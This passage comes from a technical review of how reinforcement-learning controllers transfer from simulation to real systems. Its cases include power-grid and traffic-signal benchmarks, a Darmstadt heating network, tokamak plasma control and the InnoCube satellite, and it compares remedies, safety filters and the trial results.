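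Malik then ran the controllers on a larger grid without retraining them. All of them, including the ordinary policy, survived the full 200 steps. Average peak loading was 0.88 for the ordinary policy and 0.87 for the hierarchical policy with the filter, which overrode it 10 or 12 times per run, depending on the table. Without the filter, the hierarchical policy came closer to the limit, at 0.98. This is some evidence that the filter helps the hierarchical policy, but not that the two together transfer better than the ordinary policy. On another unseen grid, the hierarchical policy with the filter survived 190 steps on average, so at least one run ended early.

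Malik's test is also short, which makes surviving it less impressive. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that each step in Grid2Op's test data is five minutes, so the test's 200 steps cover less than 17 hours. RL2Grid's test lasts a month, or about 8,000 steps. PPO's score of 0.06 on the 36-substation grid corresponds to about 480 steps, or 40 hours. A controller can therefore survive all of Malik's test and still fail on the second day of a longer one.

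### When the filter predicts its own simulator

Like the implicit safe set algorithm in Safety Gym, Malik's filter makes its predictions with the same simulator it is tested in. The predictions don't account for future line failures or changes in demand, but their physics is exactly right. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute model. The 98% limit leaves such a model little room for error. If it predicts a loading of 97.5% and the true value is 3% higher, the line is at 100.4% of capacity.

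In the quadrotor comparison, Krasowski and colleagues also drew the test disturbances from the stated range they had used to compute the safe set. The comparison recorded zero violations, but it didn't test the proof's assumptions. Krasowski and colleagues expect the results to carry over to real systems, because engineers can check that a simplified model and its disturbance range cover the plant's recorded behaviour.

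Methods without a filter also benefit from the match, because they are trained and tested on the same physics. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn that a controller may violate constraints in deployment that it satisfies in theory, because simulation models differ from real systems. They find that tests in real environments are rare and mostly limited to low-risk cases such as managing energy in buildings.

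RL2Grid also differs from real grids in known ways. Its demand data are synthetic, and real transmission grids can have thousands of connection points. The simulator disconnects a line after a lasting overload, whereas operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. It lets the controller connect any piece of equipment to either of a substation's two connection points, which real substations don't always allow. Operators must ensure the grid can withstand the failure of any single component, but the benchmark tests only a random selection of failures.

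### What a matched simulator can settle

When a method is tested in the same simulator it trained in, failures are more informative than successes. If the method exceeds its limit there, model error can't be the cause, so the engineer has reason to reject it before any trial on the plant. The 87 navigation results over the limit are evidence of this kind. A method with no violations has been shown to stay within its limit only in the easiest case, where the simulator it trained in matches the system it is tested on.

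Benchmarks can also rank methods, provided that everyone runs the same code, because the rankings depend partly on the programs and settings used. Ji and colleagues compared their version of the FOCOPS method with the original program. In a task where a car presses buttons, the safety cost was 1.2 times the limit with their version and 6 times the limit with the original. On the same task, a Lagrangian method was 8% over the limit in their version, but 22% and 37% under it in two other implementations.

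Detailed results can expose failures that an average hides. Ji and colleagues write that all eight methods kept their average cost within the limit in the speed-limit tasks. This is true for the Lagrangian version of the TRPO algorithm, which averaged 0.98 times the limit over the six tasks. But in the task with a simulated human body, its cost was 2.38 times the limit. Similarly, Lagrangian PPO exceeded the limit in the fewest navigation tasks, but its costs during training reached both higher highs and lower lows than CPO's. Simulated runs are easy to repeat, so a benchmark could also report how often a single run goes badly wrong.

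Benchmarks can also measure how much reward is lost by being cautious. In the speed-limit tasks, Lagrangian PPO reduced the cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. The trade-off varies between tasks, however. In a task where a racing car had to reach goals, Lagrangian TRPO kept within the cost limit and earned 19% more reward than ordinary PPO, which had more than four times the permitted cost. The loss of reward is likely to be greater on a real plant than in a matched simulator, because the engineer has to add a margin for model error.

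*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of robot tasks in which researchers can deliberately disturb the control signals, the sensor readings and the robot's inertia, and repeat exactly the same disturbances for every method.

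## Tests that change the simulator on purpose

A sim-to-sim test replaces the plant with a second simulator that differs from the training simulator in a known way. For example, As and colleagues added tyre forces to the second simulator when they tested SPiDR. Unlike a real plant, the second simulator can replay exactly the same hour with and without the difference, and a crash in it does no physical damage.

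If a test changes one part of the simulator and keeps the policy, demand and weather the same, any loss must come from that change. On a real hot-water tank, the sensors, boiler and mixing all differ from the simulator at once, so an engineer observes only their combined effect.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released an early collection of such tests, the real-world RL suite, with *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020). They defined nine challenges that real systems pose for learners. For every challenge except explainability, they built altered versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks. They also combined several challenges in one environment and tested two leading learning algorithms on it. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a later suite with a similar purpose, on which standard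 algorithms were competitive with rule-based controllers.

### Ten road networks and 33 changes

Sim2Signal, the traffic-light benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues, measures how much each change hurts performance and tests 18 remedies. It trains policies in the traffic simulator CityFlow and then runs them in another, SUMO. The ten road networks come from Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each city provides a single junction and a larger network with up to 16 signals. The two base controllers are DQN, a standard learning algorithm, and PressLight, a learning algorithm designed for traffic signals.

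Al Rafi and colleagues first calibrated the vehicles so that the same policy produced similar average travel times in both simulators. The remaining difference was between 0.3 and 19 seconds, depending on the network and controller. The published losses include this difference, which matters for the mildest changes. At the single junction in Cologne, DQN's average travel time was 42.1 seconds in CityFlow and 55.4 seconds in SUMO before any deliberate change. The published loss with slight sensor noise is 13.7 seconds, which includes the 13.3-second difference between the simulators.

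They then changed SUMO in 33 ways, grouped by the four places where a simulator and a plant can differ. Sixteen settings affect what the controller measures. Some add random errors to the readings, with standard deviations from 3 to 20. Others limit the detectors' range to between 10 and 100 metres from the stop line, or make each lane's detector fail with a probability of 5% to 70%. A failed detector reads zero for the whole hour, as if the lane were empty. The lower failure rates are realistic. In a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors, 25% reported no data at all. The remaining four of the sixteen settings combine all three problems.

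Nine settings affect the controller's actions. In four, a signal change takes effect 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds after the controller requests it, as happens at junctions that display a countdown. The controller makes a decision every 10 seconds, so two to six decisions are pending at any time. The other five impose US rules on which signal phase may follow which and how long a phase must last. Three of these forbid about 43% of the possible phase changes, and the strictest allows only one successor to each phase. If the controller requests a forbidden change, the current phase continues. Only the Tempe and Bullhead City networks have the signal plans needed for this test.

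Four settings change how people drive. In the snow setting, cars accelerate at 0.5 m/s² instead of 2.6 and brake at 1.5 m/s² instead of 4.5. The other three represent rain, lightly loaded vehicles and heavily loaded vehicles.

The last four settings score the controller on an objective it wasn't trained on, which may emphasise efficiency, emissions, near-collisions or fairness between approaches. A remedy receives only one total score per simulated hour. Writing such an objective was difficult. An early fairness score rated gridlock above a fair controller, because traffic on every approach is equally stuck in gridlock. Al Rafi and colleagues corrected this by adding a penalty for waiting.

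### How much each change costs

The table below shows how many seconds each change added to DQN's average travel time. The values are medians over the ten networks, calculated from the published results. The last column shows the added time with a remedy that estimates what has changed: a neural network that reconstructs the true sensor readings, a prediction of the delayed state (Delayed-Q), or driving parameters fitted to data from SUMO.

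| Change in SUMO | No remedy | Domain randomization | Estimating what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise, standard deviation 20 | 207 | 68 | 49 |
| Detection range of 10 m | 729 | 117 | 271 |
| Detectors fail with probability 20% | 48 | 143 | 59 |
| Signals respond 20 s late | 404 | not tested | 22 |
| Signals respond 60 s late | 529 | not tested | 85 |
| Rain | 89 | 41 | 35 |
| Snow | 218 | 108 | 93 |

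Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that every kind of change worsens performance, and that delays as a group worsen it most. Forbidden phase changes are among the least harmful. At the single junction in Bullhead City, a 20-second delay raised the average travel time from 127 to 2,171 seconds, and only 112 vehicles got through in an hour. With Delayed-Q, the average travel time was 139 seconds and 1,370 vehicles got through.

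The most harmful kind of change was therefore also one of the easiest to correct, so the size of a loss doesn't indicate how much of it a remedy can recover. Estimating what has changed tends to work better than making the policy insensitive to it, but in the table, domain randomization left less than half the loss that reconstruction did when detectors covered only 10 metres. Detectors with such a short range miss cars further back, which may leave too little information for reconstruction.

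Some of the loss in bad weather comes from causes other than the policy. Al Rafi and colleagues also ran a simple timer that gives each phase 30 seconds and reads no sensors. At the single junction in Cologne, snow raised average travel time from 114 to 290 seconds with the timer and from 55 to 304 seconds with the learned controller. Much of the learned controller's increase probably comes from slower cars.

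The timer is also a useful comparison for an operator who needs a fallback controller. DQN was faster than the timer on all ten networks in unaltered SUMO, but the timer was faster on seven of them under the strongest sensor noise with no remedy. Comparing the two only under matched conditions would not show an operator when to switch to the timer.

### Acting on the predicted state

Delay-aware prediction works because the controller has a record of the commands it has already sent. Suppose the tank's boiler responds two control steps late. The water is at 82 °C, and the last two commands, both "high", will each warm it by 1.2 °C, so it will be at 84.4 °C when the next command takes effect. A policy that responds to the present 82 °C might choose "high" again and heat the water to 85.6 °C, above the tank's limit. Delayed-Q avoids this by applying the policy to the predicted 84.4 °C.

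With $m$ pending decisions, Delayed-Q starts from the present state, $\hat s_t=s_t$, and repeatedly applies a learned model $f$ of the plant:

$$\hat s_{t+k+1}=f(\hat s_{t+k},\,a_{t+k-m}),\qquad k=0,\dots,m-1 .$$

Delayed-Q then chooses its action from the predicted state, $a_t=\pi(\hat s_{t+m})$. The other predictive remedy, PRLight, forecasts the traffic after the countdown in a single step. With a 20-second delay, PRLight's median loss was 29 seconds, close to Delayed-Q's 22 seconds.

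Training with the delay is not enough if the policy responds only to the present readings. Oblivious-Q, a remedy that worked this way, had a median loss of 297 seconds, about the same as that of a policy given the same amount of extra training without any delay (300 seconds). The present readings don't show which commands are still on their way, so the same readings can require different actions.

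All these remedies assumed a delay of 20 seconds. When the true delay was 60 seconds, Delayed-Q allowed for only two of the six pending decisions but still recovered most of the loss. This is encouraging for travel time, but a hard constraint tolerates less error. A prediction of the tank's temperature that left out four pending "high" commands would be 4.8 °C too low.

### Making the simulator behave like the plant

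Grounded action transformation, or GAT, corrects the simulator by changing the actions that enter it. Researchers first used it for robots, and *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and on the plant, and record the transitions in both.
2. Train a forward model $f_{real}$ on the plant's data. It predicts the plant's next state from the present state and an action.
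3. Train an inverse model $f_{sim}^{-1}$ on the simulator's data. It finds the action that would take the simulator from one given state to another.
4. Continue training in the simulator, but replace each action $a$ that the policy chooses with

$$\hat a=f_{sim}^{-1}\big(s,\;f_{real}(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose a surplus of 100 kilowatts warms the simulated tank by 0.4 °C per step, but the real tank by 0.8 °C because only half its water mixes. When the policy requests 100 kilowatts, the forward model predicts a rise of 0.8 °C. The inverse model finds that the simulator needs 200 kilowatts to produce this rise, so the simulator receives 200. The policy learns that 100 kilowatts has a strong effect and requests less. On the plant, its actions go to the burner unchanged.

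This requires no knowledge of why the tank warms faster, but it works only if some simulator action can reproduce the plant's behaviour. A burner has a wide range of settings, but a traffic light has only a few phases, and none makes simulated cars pull away as slowly as they would in snow. This may be why basic GAT recovered almost nothing when driving behaviour changed. *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (2023) and *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (2025) adapt the method to traffic signals, the latter to networks with several junctions. Both versions did better than basic GAT in Sim2Signal, but only about as well as domain randomization, which uses no data from the second simulator.

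GAT was more successful with forbidden phase changes, where an action does have a different effect in the two simulators. Adding an action shield, which replaces a forbidden action with the policy's highest-ranked permitted one, improved its results further. Domain randomization with the same shield recovered the most performance.

In Sim2Signal, GAT could train its forward model on 100 hours of simulated traffic in SUMO. Collecting the same data on real streets would mean that drivers spend those hours under a policy that is still adapting to them.

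### When a remedy makes things worse

Failed detectors caused the smallest median loss among the measurement problems, but remedies often increased it. At the single junction in Tempe, the original policy lost 12 seconds when detectors failed with a probability of 50%. Policies trained with the six remedies lost between 90 and 342 seconds. Their training combined noise, short detection ranges and failures, so they may have learned to compensate for problems that weren't present in this test.

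The three remedies for the hidden objective also had mixed results. Only reward inference, which estimates the hidden weights from trial runs and then retrains the policy, improved on the original policy. It had an advantage because it could keep the original policy if nothing else scored better. The other two had to deploy one of their new policies, and on average they did worse than no remedy.

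An operator therefore can't assume that extra robustness training is harmless. The comparison, if anything, favors the remedies. For changes in measurements, actions and driving, Al Rafi and colleagues report the average of each remedy's best five evaluations in SUMO, but only a single evaluation of the original policy. They chose this rule deliberately, so that any remaining loss would be hard to dismiss. But to find the best five policies on real streets, an operator would have to try the worse ones there too.

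The exact figures are also uncertain because each result comes from one training run. The published standard deviations describe the five best evaluations within a run, not the variation between runs. Some results look odd for this reason. On the larger Cologne network, the original policy lost 77 seconds when detectors failed with a probability of 5%, but only 14 seconds at 20%. Which detectors failed probably mattered more than how many. Conclusions that hold across many networks are more reliable, and results from the two base controllers support them. After the best remedy, the two controllers' losses were within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases.

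### From travel time to safety limits

Sim2Signal mainly tests performance. Travel time can show gridlock, but not whether a controller causes dangerous situations. SUMO makes vehicles stop in an emergency instead of colliding, so a crash count would be almost useless as a safety measure. The safety objective instead counts vehicles that come within 1.5 seconds of hitting the car in front at their current speeds. A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 8 m/s counts, because it would hit the other car in 1.25 seconds. This measure covers only rear-end conflicts, not crossing traffic, and the benchmark has no pedestrians.

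*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) measures violations directly. A classifier predicts whether a voltage will leave its limits, and a learned controller then decides how much power to curtail. With a correct grid model, this reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9%, and noise made little difference. With a mismatched grid model, the reduction was 79.6%, so the share that remained was almost 19 times as large, and 301 cases still had violations. The classifier missed many more violations and the controller curtailed too little power, problems that a test with noise alone would not have revealed.

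Replacing the whole simulator is another option. He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, studied a virtual power plant, a group of solar panels, batteries, electric cars and air-conditioning systems that one operator controls together. They trained policies in a simple model that treats the network as a single point, and tested them in OpenDSS, which calculates voltages and losses along the lines. Three of the controllers had these operating costs:

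| Controller | Cost in training simulator | Cost in OpenDSS | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy that sets every device directly | 33,785 | 37,816 | 11.9% |
| Learned policy that sets modes for an optimiser | 30,685 | 33,515 | 9.2% |
| Language model that sets modes for an optimiser | 30,942 | 32,679 | 5.6% |

In OpenDSS, the policy that controlled every device directly cost about 11% more than the method it might replace, a conventional optimiser with fixed settings, which cost 34,172. Of the other two controllers, the one that cost less in the training simulator cost more in OpenDSS, so an engineer who chose between them using only the training simulator would have picked the wrong one.

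This kind of test is closer to a real deployment, where many things differ at once, but it can't show whether voltages, line losses or something else caused the loss. Al Rafi and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so they can identify the cause of a loss, though most of their tests don't show how several changes interact. Like SPiDR's penalty, both approaches miss any effect that all the simulators leave out, such as the hot water in the tank's pipes.

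## Trials on real machines after training in simulation

Trials on the real plant include the effects that every simulator leaves out, but the runs are few and short.

### Three days on a heating network

The Darmstadt heating network used in the tank examples belongs to the ETA Research Factory. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes heat alone. A buffer tank separates the producers from the consumers. The controller can charge and discharge a second tank, the active storage, which lets it run the combined units when electricity prices are favourable and use the heat later. Lademann and colleagues consider this the only one of the factory's three thermal networks that allows repeatable experiments, because the weather hardly affects it.

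Several design choices keep the learned controller close to familiar operation. Its three settings per component come from the old rules, and the program blocks any action that would stop a power unit within three hours of its start. If the old rules have to take over as the fallback, the learned controller resumes once the middle of the buffer tank is back within its limits.

Over a two-day validation period, the simulator's energy totals differed from the measurements by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. However, the calibration pushed several parameters to the edge of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining model errors or faulty measurements.

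The table compares the learned controller with the old rules. On the plant, both faced the same operating mode and the same heat and electricity demand:

| Measure | Rules, simulated (90 days) | Learned, simulated (90 days) | Rules, real (3 days) | Learned, real (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
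| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of a power unit (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut operating costs by 18% compared with the rules and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the plant, its operating costs were 4% higher than under the rules, and the water fell short of its target by three times as much. Only emissions were still better, by about 1%. The learned controller's total daily penalty was about a quarter smaller than the rules' in simulation but three times as large on the plant.

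None of these measures counts violations of the safety limits. The shortfall compares the temperature at the top of the buffer tank with the target of 70 °C (55 °C when the network heats only the building), while the safety limits apply to the middle of the tank. An average shortfall of 3.5 K could occur whether the tank always stayed within its limits or dropped below 45 °C for a few minutes. Lademann and colleagues describe the controller as operationally stable, but their results are much better evidence about its performance than about its safety.

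### Why the savings disappeared

Three days is a short test, and the tanks started each run with different amounts of heat. Ten cubic metres of water that start 10 °C warmer contain about 116 extra kilowatt-hours, and this extra heat affects the daily average 30 times as much in a three-day run as in a 90-day one. Lademann and colleagues normalise their measures to make the runs comparable, but a cost difference of 0.3 cents could still be due to chance.

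The temperature result is harder to dismiss. If the shortfall is an average over the three days, then to explain the extra 2.4 K, a bad start would have to have left the water, for example, 20 K too cold for almost nine hours.

The learned controller also kept the active storage on permanently, alternated frequently between charging and discharging, and never started the second power unit. This helped stability by making the network respond more slowly to disturbances, but the controller didn't take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues blame the lack of forecasts among the policy's inputs, the reward weights, and a discount factor that undervalued later savings.

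These explanations account for a mediocre policy but not for the gap between simulator and plant, because the policy had the same inputs, reward and discount factor in simulation, where it beat the rules. The average run of a power unit is a better clue. Under the learned controller, it rose from 4.4 hours in simulation to 10.8 on the plant, while under the rules it fell. Different demand in the two periods may explain part of this, but it suggests that the policy encountered situations on the plant that were rare in its training.

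The active storage is a likely source of the mismatch, because the policy relied heavily on it and the heat stored in its layered water is hard to measure. Two days of accurate energy totals don't rule out large errors in the temperature at a particular hour or in how the storage responds to constant switching.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the engineering work for residential heating and cooling but was somewhat less accurate and robust. The difficulties included starting the controller safely and a mismatch between the actions it chose and what the equipment could carry out. In *Supplementary Material*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) published data for Darmstadt from simulated and real runs, including runs with model predictive control. Other researchers can use the data to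 check whether a controller with an explicit model loses as much performance as one without when it moves from simulation to the real plant.

### Holding a plasma in shape

A tokamak, a much faster and more complicated machine, gave better results four years earlier. It is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils confine a plasma, a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. The coils must control the plasma's position, shape and electric current. Engineers usually design a separate controller for each task and add a program that estimates the plasma's shape in real time.

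*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) replaced all of this with one neural network. On TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, the network read 92 magnetic and electrical signals and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It learned entirely in a simulator and ran on the machine without further training.

The simulator solves a well-established equation for the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure. Some properties of the plasma, such as its electrical resistance, vary between experiments. Degrave and colleagues accounted for this with domain randomization, using ranges based on earlier experiments. They also modelled the delays and noise of the sensors and power supplies.

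The engineers knew that the simulator was unreliable in certain conditions, so they ended any training episode that reached those conditions or gave it a poor reward. They call this "learned-region avoidance". Like SPiDR's penalty, it keeps the policy away from states where its training data are unreliable, but the engineers have to identify those states themselves. In Darmstadt, a similar rule might have penalised rapid switching of the active storage.

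The same method dealt with a fault in the power supplies. When a coil's current changed direction and the requested voltage was too low, a supply could get stuck and deliver no current for some time. Degrave and colleagues marked currents near zero as undesirable in training. The policy learned to request higher voltages when reversing a current, and the supplies no longer got stuck.

In the main test, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over control after 87 milliseconds. The learned controller then changed the plasma's current, shape and position as planned. Over the next 0.9 seconds, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape, well within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. The shape measurement is accurate to only about a centimetre, so the true error may have been somewhat larger.

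Further experiments produced plasmas in more difficult shapes, with errors of up to 1.6 centimetres. One of these plasmas was so unstable that a small vertical displacement would have nearly tripled in 0.7 milliseconds, or seven control steps. In another test, the controller kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds. During training, the simulation stopped when the controller broke an operational limit, such as the maximum coil current. This teaches the controller to respect the limit but doesn't guarantee that it will.

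### Later tokamak experiments

Some steady errors remained, and each new task could take three days of training or longer. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) addressed both problems and confirmed its simulated improvements in new experiments on TCV. Reinforcement learning has since spread to magnetic control on four more tokamaks (DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U), according to Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026). Other groups have used it to avoid an instability (Seo, Kim and colleagues, *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, 2024) or to plan how to shut a plasma down (Wang, Pau and colleagues, *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, 2025).

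The DIII-D experiments are especially useful because they tested the controllers outside their training conditions. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained their first controllers in simulations where the plasma gradually cooled. On the machine, one of these controllers faced stronger heating than in its reference case. It held the centre of the plasma in place, but its total coil current was 15% lower, and the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. These controllers' errors generally grew with the plasma's pressure.

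For the second session, Subbotin and colleagues trained new controllers with measured temperature and density profiles, which they scaled up or down in each episode. With these controllers, changes in heating had no visible effect on the plasma's position. In most of 11 experiments, the average shape error was below 1.2 centimetres. These figures cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each run, which leaves out the moments when conditions were changing.

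The vertical error in the position of the X-point, where the magnetic field lines at the plasma's edge cross, stayed large. It was typically 4 centimetres, compared with 0.4 centimetres horizontally. The X-point's height depends on how the current is distributed near the edge, which the training procedure didn't control. The errors clustered around a fixed value instead of zero, and Subbotin and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between simulator and machine was the main limit on precision.

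The learned controllers ran at the end of experiments that other scientists had scheduled, so a failure would have had minor consequences. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), which tested a related neural controller on TCV, still lists routine use as future work. Adishchev and colleagues went beyond shape control and trained one controller to take a small plasma up to full current, but only in simulation. It held the required configuration to the end in 58% of 1,024 test cases, and in only 28% of those with the highest target currents.

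### Turning a satellite

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. It turns by spinning three internal wheels, each of which rotates its body in the opposite direction. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a policy in simulation to control the wheels once a second. In October 2025, the policy became the first learned controller to orient a spacecraft in orbit.

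The motion of a rigid body in space is simple to simulate. Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's moments of inertia by 15% in training and added sensor noise based on measurements in a vacuum chamber. They left out several faults in the wheels. A wheel could ignore commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. It sometimes stopped responding near zero speed, and its speed reading could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The team could have added these faults to the simulator after launch but left them out to test how well the policy would cope.

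In December 2025, the policy carried out seven manoeuvres in a row, six of them the same turn. As in simulation, it settled within 1° of the target on every axis each time and stayed there. But settling took almost twice as long on average, at 44 to 96 seconds compared with 14 to 38 in simulation. A second series with six different turns gave a similar result.

In the same two tests, the satellite's standard controller settled within 1° in only three of seven manoeuvres and two of six. The comparison isn't fair, because its designers needed an accuracy of only 17° and put little effort into tuning it. The accuracy figures come from adding up the satellite's own measurements of its rotation, so they show how well the policy followed its sensors, but not exactly where the satellite was pointing.

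A "Safety Cage" ran alongside the policy. It capped the wheel speeds and would have switched off the controller if the satellite had turned faster than 20° per second. The cap works through conservation of angular momentum. If everything starts at rest, then

$$I_{sat}\,\omega_{sat}=I_{wheel}\,\omega_{wheel},$$

where $I$ is the moment of inertia and $\omega$ the speed of rotation. With the published values, a wheel at its cap of 1,500 revolutions per minute turns the satellite at about 12° per second around one of its short axes, however badly the policy behaves. Around the long axis, the cap of 700 revolutions per minute still allows about 24° per second, so the satellite also needs the monitor that switches the controller off.

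This protection doesn't depend on the policy or its training simulator. It is possible because InnoCube is safe even when tumbling without control, as its solar panels still produce enough power. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so the tests didn't show how well it would work in an emergency.

### Learning on the machine itself

Djebko and colleagues had to retrain their policy on the ground when the operators tightened the safety limits after launch. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) instead let a policy keep learning on the plant while a physics-based controller, which they call the teacher and whose only task is safety, supervises it.

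The method scales the set of permitted states by a factor $\eta$ to get a smaller inner set. For the hot-water tank, permitted temperatures run from 45 to 85 °C, or 20 °C either side of 65 °C, so $\eta=0.8$ gives an inner set from 49 to 81 °C. The learner controls the tank inside the inner set. When the temperature reaches 81 °C, the teacher takes over until the tank is back inside, whereas the Darmstadt fallback takes over only at 85 °C.

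The learner also trains on the teacher's actions. It stores its own experience and the teacher's separately, and draws a mixture of both for each update. In a batch of $n$ examples, the number from the teacher is

$$\min\big\{n,\ \lceil n\,(\rho_1 V(s)+\rho_2)\rceil\big\},$$

where $V(s)$ rises from 0 at the centre of the permitted range to 1 at its edge, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are settings. For the tank, $V$ is the squared distance from 65 °C divided by 400. With $\rho_1=1$ and $\rho_2=0$, a batch of 100 contains 36 examples from the teacher at 77 °C and 64 at 81 °C. The learner therefore gets the most practice in recovering from danger when it is close to danger, a situation that ordinary random sampling would rarely include.

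Mao and colleagues call the teacher's safety assured if the teacher keeps the plant inside the outer set, uses only permitted actions and returns the plant to the inner set within a limited time. The teacher must be designed to meet these conditions, so the guarantee again depends on knowledge of the plant. If hot water in the pipes can warm the tank by 5 °C after the burner stops, a teacher without a cooler can't meet them with a margin of 4 °C. Mao and colleagues tested the method on a real four-legged robot, a simulated one and a cart that balances a pole.

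Policies can also learn from scratch on real hardware where failure does no harm. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* describes a platform that costs less than 400 dollars, not counting two computers. One computer runs a video game, and the other receives images of the screen from a camera and controls the game through an electronic keyboard emulator. A policy trained in simulation lost 1,160% of human-level performance when it moved to this set-up, which presumably means that it had played far better than people in simulation. A policy trained directly on the real set-up reached about 49% of human level after 10 million steps.

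The game's rules are the same in both settings, so this gap must come from the images the policy receives and the timing of its actions. The camera image contains blur, reflections and flicker, and each key press takes 116 milliseconds. The simulated game also pauses until the policy chooses an action, while the real one keeps running.

### Why some controllers transferred better

The trials differ in several ways at once, so they can't isolate the effect of any one of them:

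| Trial | Knowledge of the physics | Measurements | Time between decisions | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darmstadt heating network | Component models; layering and some control logic uncertain | Three temperatures per tank, demand, prices | 180 s | Old rules, after a limit is broken |
| TCV tokamak | Established equations; uncertain plasma properties | 92 magnetic and electrical signals | 0.1 ms | Conventional controller until the handover |
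| DIII-D tokamak | Established equations; simplified heat transport | At least 69 magnetic signals, plus coil currents | 0.25 ms | Optional separate control of vertical position |
| InnoCube satellite | Simple mechanics; wheel faults left out | Rotation, wheel speeds, magnetic field | 1 s | Speed caps and automatic switch-off |
| Video-game platform | Exact | One camera | Set by the game | None needed |

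Good knowledge of the physics probably helped on the tokamaks and the satellite, but accurate physics is not enough if the simulator gets the sensors or the timing wrong. The video-game platform had a perfect model of the game and still showed a large gap between simulation and reality. Degrave and colleagues modelled the sensors and the timing in detail for their tokamak. Djebko and colleagues missed some of the delays, and their satellite settled more slowly than predicted.

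Fast plants require fast computation, but they give the policy many chances to correct errors. The TCV controller made about 9,000 decisions in 0.9 seconds, while the Darmstadt controller made 1,440 in three days. If a coil is weaker than in the simulator, the sensors register the error within a fraction of a millisecond and the policy can compensate. In a heating network, the effects of charging a tank may take hours to appear.

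The task also matters. The tokamak and satellite controllers had to follow a target and could measure their distance from it. The Darmstadt controller had to minimise cost, and no sensor can measure how much cheaper another schedule would have been. The difference in task doesn't explain everything, since the supply temperature was measurable and the policy still let it fall.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of measure. The satellite trial counts as a success because its final accuracy matched the simulation, but its settling time also showed a large sim-to-real gap. The Darmstadt controller was also compared with a stronger baseline, a set of rules that already worked well, while the satellite's standard controller was never designed for high precision.

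The protection behind each controller determined how much the engineers could risk, but it doesn't explain how well the policies transferred. Stopping was acceptable on the satellite, and a failed tokamak run ended an experiment. Failure would be more serious in a fusion power plant. Subbotin and colleagues suggest treating the range of conditions used in training as the limit of normal operation in such a plant, and activating its protection systems as soon as the plasma leaves that range. This requires sensors that can detect when that happens.

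## Learned controllers in long field runs and regular operation

Few learned controllers have gone from short trials into regular operation. The most detailed counts of how many studies test controllers outside simulation are for buildings. Wang and Hong's 2020 review, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite, found that 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for building control applied it in a real building. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on field tests of the two methods. Such papers make up about 4% of research in the area. Most of the field tests probably used predictive control. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) cites earlier reviews that found 14 published field tests of predictive control in commercial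 buildings and three of reinforcement learning.

Surveys of power systems suggest that learned controllers are mostly still at the research stage, but give no percentage. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control*, write that existing studies train their controllers in detailed simulations, not on real systems. Su and colleagues describe most of the work as "theoretical exploration". In the process industry, Bloor and colleagues describe many methods that tune or assist a PID controller instead of replacing it. In March 2023, the market research firm IoT Analytics searched public sources and found only one plant that had formally adopted reinforcement learning for direct control.

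Tests in real buildings can also overstate what a controller saves. The 104 papers include 80 on commercial buildings, and 46 of these controlled only part of a building. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, point out that none of the 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring rooms when reporting savings. If a controller lets one room cool down, that room needs less heating, but its neighbours lose heat through the shared walls and need more. When energy prices change slowly, the overestimate relative to the true savings is

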